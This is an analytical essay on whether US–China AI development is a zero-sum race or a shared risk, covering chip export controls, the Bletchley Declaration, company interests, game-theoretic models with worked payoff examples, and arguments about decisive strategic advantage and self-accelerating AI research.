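# Is AI a Zero-Sum Race or a Shared Risk? The Dispute over Openness and Security

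## How AI came to be described as a race

Governments and companies describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. One is as a race between countries, above all the United States and China, in which the winner takes most of the economic and military reward. The other is as a shared risk, in which an accident, misuse or loss of control would harm every rival, whoever caused it. The race view gives governments a reason to keep their chips, models and research from competitors, while the shared-risk view gives them a reason to tell competitors at least some of what they know. The United States acted on the first view when it issued export rules aimed at China in October 2022, and on the second when it joined China in a declaration on AI risk in November 2023.

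The dispute involves two questions. One is whether the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss and neither can benefit from cooperating. The other is whether openness weakens security. People often answer the two together, but the answer to one does not settle the other. Someone may think the rivalry is entirely real and still believe that withholding technology hurts the country that withholds it, for instance because its firms lose customers. Someone who thinks the danger is shared may want developers to publish less, since criminals can get a model from the open internet as easily as scientists can.

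### Models, chips and the firms that make them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. It stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it has not changed.

Such a model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes more of them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

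This is why so much of the dispute concerns hardware. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but very few firms can make an advanced chip. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many of the components and processes involved. They can therefore withhold these from others, usually through export controls, which are laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods or technology to listed buyers abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules, some of which also cover goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

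Developers can likewise withhold the model itself. A company with a closed model keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers and sells access. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify them, and cannot recall the copies afterwards. Other developers can still imitate a closed model without seeing its weights, through a technique called distillation. They send many questions to the stronger model, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones.

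The leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). A September 2026 editorial in the Indian newspaper Mint named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as their main Chinese challengers, with low-cost models often released with open weights.

Estimates vary of the American lead over China in AI, meaning the time China would need to reach current American capability. PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* collected several in January 2026. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thought that a Chinese company matches the best new American model after roughly six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put Chinese models six months behind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, had said "nanoseconds", a figure of speech rather than a measurement. Mint took a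 figure of 4.4 months from a Mozilla report, but this compares the top American closed models with the best open-weight models from any country, so it reflects the gap between closed and open models at least as much as the gap between countries.

### The race language, 2021 to 2026

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics, gave an early official statement of the race view that was more careful than most that followed. In their *Final Report* (2021), the commissioners wrote of a "race for AI supremacy" but added that it was not like the space race to the moon. The chair and vice chair, Schmidt and Work, were blunter in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calling China a peer in many areas of AI and insisting that the United States must win the part of the competition that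 sharpens its rivalry with Beijing. They also warned that a single plant, across 110 miles of water from China, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

Yet in *Chapter 9*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held that America could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting all technology trade, and it proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technologies. One hard problem it listed was how to preserve a hardware advantage without severely harming domestic chip firms that rely on sales in competitors' markets. Schmidt and Work wanted America to "race together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines.

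The commission had interests of its own. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google, and its members recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI research and development. Two of them abstained from two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

US policy began to match the language of a race in the autumn of 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the coming decade. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new export controls. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives their purpose as restricting China's ability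 to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. But in a public briefing the following week, bureau officials gave a broader aim from Sullivan's speech, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022).

Keeping a particular chip out of a weapons programme is a limited goal that officials could in principle say they had met. If the goal is instead to keep the largest possible lead, it has no end point, and any Chinese progress in computing, civilian or military, counts as an American loss.

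*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history of the controls in The Cairo Review, traces part of the idea to AI safety researchers who were not thinking about China. They had argued that restricting access to computing power was a practical way to control AI development, whoever was doing it, and so prevent misuse. By this account, the concern narrowed during 2021 and 2022 from misuse in general to China in particular. If that is right, a tool meant to address a shared risk came to be used in the race.

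The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in late 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The Cairo Review treats them as showing that Chinese firms could build advanced models despite the controls. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called DeepSeek's abilities over-hyped and said the company might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, which is an argument for keeping the controls. The release alone could not settle the disagreement, because nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have built without the controls.

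By July 2025, the US government was officially describing AI as a race. Its AI Action Plan of that month begins by claiming that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House said America had to win this race as it had won the space race, a comparison that the commissioners of 2021 had rejected. The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits.

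Because this idea of victory makes the size of the ecosystem decisive, the White House wanted to export American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join its alliance, while denying advanced chips to adversaries. It also wanted American developers to publish open weights. Such models had "geostrategic value" because foreign businesses and universities might adopt them as their standard. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. A government that believes it is in a race may therefore still favor openness, depending on what it thinks will win the race.

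The belief that AI is a race crosses party lines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described it as a rare conviction that Donald Trump and Joe Biden share. Senator Jim Banks' *JUST IN* (2026) records that by June 2026 members of Congress were speaking of an "indefinite race" with China, which is an odd description, since a race normally has a finish line and a winner.

Trump described AI as a race on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He did not deny that the technology carried risks, and according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*,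 he suggested that winning would help to deal with them.

### The language of shared risk

The best-known official text on the other side comes from a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", mainly because people might misuse them or developers might fail to keep them in line with human intent. They wrote that many of these risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries can therefore best address them together.

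The declaration's signatories promised rather little. They resolved to build a common scientific understanding of the risks, but each would write its own policies, which could vary with national circumstances. On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed the safety testing of frontier models with the leading AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, but not China, which had signed the declaration. The declaration is good evidence that the rivals could agree on a description of the danger, but weak evidence that they would make sacrifices to reduce it. The United States did not relax its chip controls in response to the declaration.

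China's government has since continued to describe AI in terms of cooperation. When Trump repeated his line on 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that AI affects the common well-being of humanity and asked for an "open, inclusive and universally beneficial" environment in place of "malicious competition" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*). Two months earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in China. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece hostile to the project, emphasizes that the United States is not a member.

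China cannot buy the best chips, so it benefits if other countries accept that technology should flow freely. Its companies also give away capable models, so it benefits if the world builds on them. But Beijing has not given up competing. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence interpreted China's planning documents as showing that Beijing expects AI to reshape military and economic competition, and the commission's leaders took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

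Chinese scholars have argued that AI is a shared risk in terms that depend less on official goodwill. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the race story is misleading because supply chains, researchers and open-source projects still cross borders. In her example of a shared danger, an AI system fails, the other country cannot tell the failure from an attack, and the speed of the systems leaves little time to find out. Both governments would want to avoid that, however much they distrust each other. She accepts that the countries will keep competing over capabilities but asks them to manage risks separately, which she admits is hard. In July 2026, Trump confirmed that he and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and would do so again, Asia Times reported.

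### What the companies want

AI companies helped to spread both descriptions. The leading laboratories at first spoke of benefits for all humanity, and Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, traces their turn towards rivalry with China over the next two years. She sees several motives. Talk of a foreign threat is one of the few things that win support from both American parties, and it can bring public money for data centres and hold off unwelcome regulation. She accepts that some executives sincerely believe the stakes are this high, and she herself thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage.

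The companies want different things from the race, however. Anthropic supports strict export controls and Nvidia opposes them, and each position suits the firm's interests. Controls hold back the Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, and they cost Nvidia sales in what was once one of its largest markets. The US government's interests are also mixed. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports a deal that let Nvidia resume selling a less powerful chip, the H20, to China in return for paying the US government 15% of the revenue.

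Warnings about shared risk meet the same suspicion. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. Analysts at PitchBook, a financial data firm, quoted in Mint, called the laboratories' safety appeals "tactical market strategies" and argued that audits and complex rules would burden small developers of open-weight models most. These suspicions don't show that either description is false, since a company can profit from a true claim.

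Amodei has described AI both as a race and as a shared risk. In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In December 2025 his company told Jones that it agreed with Trump on the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the race, and nine months later he asked the industry to slow down. A person could hold all of these positions at once if the two countries are competing but also want to avoid some of the same disasters. His critics, however, think that he changed his mind or that his commercial interests changed.

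## What makes a contest zero-sum

A contest is mixed-motive rather than zero-sum if the sides compete but also share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguish the two by how each side ranks the possible outcomes.

### How each side ranks the outcomes

Suppose two states are developing advanced AI. Each can race, going as fast as it can, or restrain itself, going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Each state faces four possible outcomes: both restrain themselves, both race, only it races, or only its rival races. How each state ranks these outcomes determines which game they are playing.

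| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
| Stag hunt | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
| Deadlock | Race alone | Both race | Both restrain | Restrain alone |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but would most like to race while the other holds back. Each does better by racing, whatever the rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. An agreement to hold back is fragile because each state would gain by breaking it, even if it fully trusted the other to comply.

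The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the story to explain why states that all want peace may still arm. Every hunter prefers the stag, so nobody has a reason to desert a group he trusts. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave is better off chasing a rabbit himself, since he will eat nothing if he stays and the other hunter goes. Trust would therefore be enough to secure cooperation, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

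In deadlock, both states would rather race together than restrain together. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it expected AI to cure diseases and raise incomes and thought the dangers slight. It would then turn down an offer of mutual restraint even from a rival it trusted completely. (Jervis uses the word "deadlock" differently, for the outcome in which neither side cooperates.)

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one state is sure that the other will race, it does best to give way, so each tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

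In a zero-sum contest, the two sides rank every outcome in opposite order. None of these four games is zero-sum, because the two sides agree on at least one comparison in each. In deadlock, both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, and in the other three games both prefer mutual restraint. A government that refuses to negotiate about AI may therefore be in a deadlock, in which both countries expect to gain by going fast, rather than in a zero-sum contest.

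### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Two states divide a prize worth 100 points. If both race or both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Racing can cause a disaster, in which case there is no prize and each state loses 100 points. If both hold back, there is no chance of disaster.

If racing is perfectly safe, the payoffs are as follows, with State A's points first.

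| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 10 | 50, 50 |

The points in every box add up to 100, so the contest is constant-sum. It is also effectively zero-sum, since subtracting 50 from every payoff makes each box add up to zero. Each state should race, because it gets 90 rather than 50 if its rival restrains, and 50 rather than 10 if its rival races. When both race, each gets 50, the same as if both had restrained, so they have nothing to gain by negotiating.

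Now suppose that disaster has a 15% chance of happening if one state races and a 30% chance if both do. A state's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of no disaster, minus 100 times the chance of disaster:

- Race alone: 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 100 = 61.5
- Restrain alone: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5
- Both race: 0.70 × 50 − 0.30 × 100 = 5

Mutual restraint is still worth 50 to each state, but a state does better by racing whether its rival restrains itself (61.5 against 50) or races (5 against −6.5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because when both race, each gets 5, which is 45 less than if both had restrained themselves.

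Next, raise the chances to 25% with one racer and 35% with two:

- Race alone: 0.75 × 90 − 0.25 × 100 = 42.5
- Restrain alone: 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5
- Both race: 0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 100 = −2.5

The game becomes a stag hunt because racing alone is now worth less than the 50 points from mutual restraint. Each state therefore prefers to restrain if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races, since that yields −2.5 points instead of −17.5.

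Finally, if the chance stays at 25% with one racer but rises to 50% with two, mutual racing is worth 0.50 × 50 − 0.50 × 100 = −25, which is worse than the −17.5 from restraining alone. A state should then hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

| Chance of disaster (one racer, two racers) | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
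| 0%, 0% | 50 | 90 | 50 | 10 | Constant-sum contest |
| 15%, 30% | 50 | 61.5 | 5 | −6.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25%, 35% | 50 | 42.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 | Stag hunt |
| 25%, 50% | 50 | 42.5 | −25 | −17.5 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

The states are equally selfish in every row. Only the danger differs, and it has to be quite large to change their behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, both states race despite a 30% chance of a disaster they both dread. With this prize, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice until the chance of disaster with one racer passes about 21%.

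The value of winning matters as much as the danger. Suppose a lone racer gets only 60 points of the prize and its rival gets 40. With the danger still at 15% and 30%, racing alone is worth 36 and restraining alone is worth 19, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears and restraint is best whatever the rival does. The claim that the leader in AI will take everything and the claim that the danger is shared thus concern different numbers in the same calculation, and both could be right.

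The states in the example also agree about the danger, but real governments may not. If one state believes there is no danger and the other accepts the 25% and 50% estimates, the first will race and the second will restrain. The cautious state then gets a tenth of the prize at best and, by its own estimate, faces a one-in-four chance of disaster. The probabilities in the example are invented, whereas formal models of AI races derive them from how much each side skimps on safety.

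Governments usually deal with each other more than once, which makes cooperation easier. Jervis notes that if a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice, and one can analyse the game much like a stag hunt. At 15% and 30%, a state that breaks an agreement gains 11.5 points once, but loses 45 points in every later round if its rival races from then on. Breaking the agreement makes sense only if the state thinks there will probably be no later rounds. Someone may think this if they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to impose its will on every rival.

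### Relative and absolute gains

The points so far measure absolute gains, meaning how well a state does regardless of how others do. A state may care instead about relative gains, meaning how much better it does than its rival. In 2022, the American officials who wanted to keep the largest possible lead over China were seeking a relative gain.

Suppose each state in the stag hunt now counts only its margin over the other. If both act alike, the margin is zero. If one races alone, its margin is 42.5 − (−17.5) = 60, and its rival's is −60. The margins always add up to zero, and racing is better whatever the rival does. The disaster hardly affects the margins because it hurts both states equally. Two governments that care only about staying ahead can therefore turn a large shared danger into a zero-sum contest.

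Few governments are so single-minded, but a much weaker concern with relative gains is enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone instead of joining in mutual restraint gives up 7.5 points, and its rival loses 67.5, nine times as much. The state will therefore race if it would give up slightly more than one point to take nine from its rival.

Whether a state should care about a rival's relative gains depends on what the rival could do with them. Jervis argues that a state benefits even from a gain that goes entirely to its rival, because this gives the rival a reason to keep cooperating. He adds that this holds only if the gain does not make the rival better able to threaten the state later. This condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same model may help both a country's businesses and its armed forces.

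### The security dilemma

Even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race. Jervis explains this by the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British called it an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis considers them partly right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but they often overlooked the threat from their own navy.

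The dilemma is worse when governments do not understand it. A government that knows its own intentions are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows this too, so it takes a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation that thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember a line from the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

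American and Chinese officials have disagreed similarly about chip controls. The US government said the controls were meant to limit China's access to chips with military uses. At the United Nations in July 2023, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing others' technological development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the speech as an example of China's own talk of geopolitical competition. Officials in each country could take the other's words or actions as evidence of hostile intent.

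According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. The Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while the programme's advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Inspections also help because they give warning of cheating. Breaking a large bargain into small steps helps too, because neither side then loses much if the other cheats on one of them.

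A government can also take the security dilemma too seriously. Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler. Partly because of how they explained the First World War, British leaders were inclined to believe that he had limited and legitimate grievances. They treated an aggressor as an insecure neighbour, and the policy contributed to the devastation of Europe.

### Does talk of a race create one?

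If states race partly because of what they expect from each other, politicians may be able to start a race by talking about one. Jervis describes how this could happen in a stag hunt. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them fear that he will leave the hunt. They then become more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

In the worked example's stag hunt, let *q* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. A state then expects 50*q* − 17.5(1 − *q*) from restraint and 42.5*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. Suppose both governments put *q* at 75%, and a year of speeches about winning AI lowers it to 60%. Both will now race, although the prize and the danger have not changed.

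Expectations do not have this effect in the other games. Trust makes no difference in a constant-sum contest or a prisoner's dilemma played once, where a state races regardless, or in a game where restraint is best whatever the rival does. In Chicken, a state that expects its rival to race has a reason to hold back, so belligerent talk might even deter the rival. So it matters a great deal whether AI is a stag hunt.

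Babic and Wong (2026), both at the University of Hong Kong, claim in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that AI development looks more like a stag hunt than a race. They define a race as a competition for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. AI models are nearly the opposite. One person's use of a model does not stop another's, and a company can shut people out, as OpenAI did with users in China, though anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. In Babic and Wong's analogy, the stag, which hunters can catch only by cooperating, stands for both the profit from commercial AI and the chance to avoid dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other.

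This argument is flawed because two countries can use the same models without both being ahead. A government that wants military superiority cannot share it with its rival. Babic and Wong also rely on the point that countries can gain more by cooperating than by working alone, but this is equally true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each country must also prefer mutual cooperation to racing ahead while the other holds back, and they offer no evidence that the United States or China does. The trust, transparency and institutions for settling disputes that they recommend also depend on that preference, because in a prisoner's dilemma a country that trusted its rival would still be tempted to race.

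Race language could also work through domestic politics, changing what a government wants rather than what it expects. Abiri describes "self-fulfilling cycles" in which politicians and companies use the race to argue against safety rules, and the lack of rules then makes everyone less secure. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. China's final rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept strict content controls. If voters or donors punish a government for holding back, restraint becomes less attractive even when the rival also holds back. In the worked stag hunt, a penalty of 8 points would be enough to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is worth only 7.5 points more than racing while the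 rival holds back.

Abiri shows convincingly that people use the race to justify deregulation. It is harder to show that they would have accepted regulation without the race, since many companies and politicians had other reasons to oppose it. The evidence about China is weaker still because, as Abiri acknowledges, outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts of its rules.

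People who think in terms of a race may also forget that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis found an example in a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both did, he wrote, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. He still favoured building, because it would be much worse if Russia built alone. He never mentioned that neither country might build, although by his own reasoning this would have left them as secure as if both had built, and saved the money.

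People have worried about race language for almost as long as they have used it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the dangers of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. It also explores other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. The most recent version of the argument is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. Its contributors worry less about whether the description is accurate than about its becoming self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who leads the project, says of the arms race that "we're making it true by using the analogy", in BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*.

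Yet Harding regards the competition as inevitable and does not think better language would end it. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of her essay, she objects to the arms-race description because it encourages nationalism, sidelines countries such as Britain and leaves fewer openings for collaboration. Another contributor, the historian Lawrence Freedman, writes that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as much as real geopolitical need does. This is more modest and more plausible than the claim that words created the rivalry.

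### The case that the rivalry is real

Many people would reply that politicians talk about a race because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accept that the language reflects real shifts in strategy, as research groups compete for scarce talent and countries such as China announce that they intend to lead. The order of events gives this reply some support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, the year China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri recounts that in 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies. If both governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, their speeches reflect a motive they would have anyway, and China would still have reasons to race even if an American president stopped talking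 about a race.

But some claims about the race have been unreliable. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer also notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Transformer reporter helped write a paper criticising the race story, and a published plan does not rule out a secret one. Still, the two countries may not be competing for the same thing. Pascal and Hwang (2019) took China's strengths in AI seriously, but complained in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that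 nobody could say what would count as winning.

### What would settle the question

The same facts often fit both views, since countries in a race will talk about it and such talk may also start one. One way to separate the views is to look for cases in which the rhetoric changed and nothing else did. If China weakened its safety rules after an American speech, while American chips, models and export controls stayed the same, the speech probably had some effect of its own. Such cases are rare because governments tend to change their rhetoric and their policies together. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, announced a race for global dominance and set out measures for winning it.

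That plan has nevertheless given the critics a small piece of evidence. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released it. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is the process the critics describe, but the evidence is one person's remark, and it is about how hard it is to argue for guardrails, not about a change in Chinese policy.

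Private records would reveal more. If the contest is a stag hunt, officials would write that they would hold back if they could trust the other side, and language that destroys trust does real damage. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, officials would want to race even against a rival they trusted. Historians usually read such documents only decades later, and those in Beijing may stay closed for longer.

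Experiments could give quicker answers. Researchers could show officials the same facts about AI, described to some as a race and to others as a shared danger, then ask whether they expect the rival to restrain itself and what they would do if they were certain it would. Different answers to the first question would mean that race language changes what officials expect, and different answers to the second would mean that it changes what they want. If both groups gave the same answers, there would be a stronger case that race language merely describes a rivalry, though officials may act differently in office from how they answer a questionnaire.

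A government could also test its rival directly by restraining itself in a small way that the rival can verify. If the rival uses the chance to pull ahead, more trust is unlikely to solve the problem. If it responds in kind, the two may be in a stag hunt, or in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both want to keep cooperating. Small steps limit what a government loses if it has misjudged its rival, but a rival that matches several of them may still race when more is at stake.

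## The argument that the leader takes everything

In the worked example, a state that raced alone took 90 of the 100 points. Some people expect the first country with very capable AI to take nearly everything and keep it for good, because they think such AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that advantage strictly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the holder must be able to "achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this phrase while arguing against the race.

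The full case for racing has five premises:

1. Very capable AI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A small lead grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. The leader can use its advantage before rivals catch up or interfere.
4. The rival will race whatever the other side does.
5. The rival's victory would be worse than the risks of racing.

Bostrom explained how one project could get far ahead of all the others if AI improved quickly enough, but The Cairo Review points out that he was not writing about competition between great powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world was at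 stake.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument. It describes two imagined futures, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and one in which they are nearly level. Anthropic thinks that a lead in AI reinforces itself, and it counts a lead by the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats to a good outcome. But it does not predict world domination, and it dislikes the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line.

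A person can doubt each of the five premises a little and still favour racing. If they give each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, they should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. With this much at stake, that might be enough to justify racing.

### Invention and adoption

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think AI could bring a decisive advantage only under two conditions. It would have to increase military power very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise keep up with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country with enough missiles hidden at sea can threaten an attacker's cities no matter how poor its own AI is.

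Some analysts worry that AI could meet the second condition by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contrasts this worry with the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, though nobody can test either claim yet.

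A country might also dominate without a single leap if it got far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A country with AI at level 30 might overwhelm one with AI at level 15, but perhaps not one with AI at level 29. If so, the size of the lead over the next competitor matters more than reaching a particular level first.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first to invent a technology matters as much as people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. Germany led in important new industries such as chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, helped by its many ordinary engineers who could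 put new machinery to use. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to armed forces. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their view, countries are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, which they expect to take decades. If they are right, a year's lead in models matters little, because everyone will need many years to put the models to use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a survey consistent with this view, in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

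Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the contest, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Some uses, however, need hardly any adoption. The company says its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself, and that Firefox's developers, with access to it, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government could use such a model against an enemy's networks within weeks, which would give it a serious advantage but would not eliminate the enemy's missiles.

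Ding's historical cases are a better guide to the AI that companies sell now than to the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner had in mind. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, whereas AI that could do the work of engineers and managers might help with its own adoption.

### How fast a lead grows

A lead measured in time can stay the same while the gap in capability widens. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable. The delay itself lengthens only if the leader has something that the follower does not get six months later, such as more chips.

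Those who expect a small lead to become decisive often predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. Cunningham and colleagues test for a slightly weaker condition they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more researchers or chips. Better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power, and that model then helps researchers improve the algorithms further.

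This process sustains itself only if three elasticities multiply to more than 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. These three measure how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much models improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort grows with better models.

Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, raising it by roughly 15% per point. The actual gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, AI systems that write and run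 software with little supervision. At that rate, seven points do not quite double research effort. The product of the three elasticities is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6, which is below 1, so progress would slow if developers stopped adding people and chips. However, the gain per point seems to be rising.

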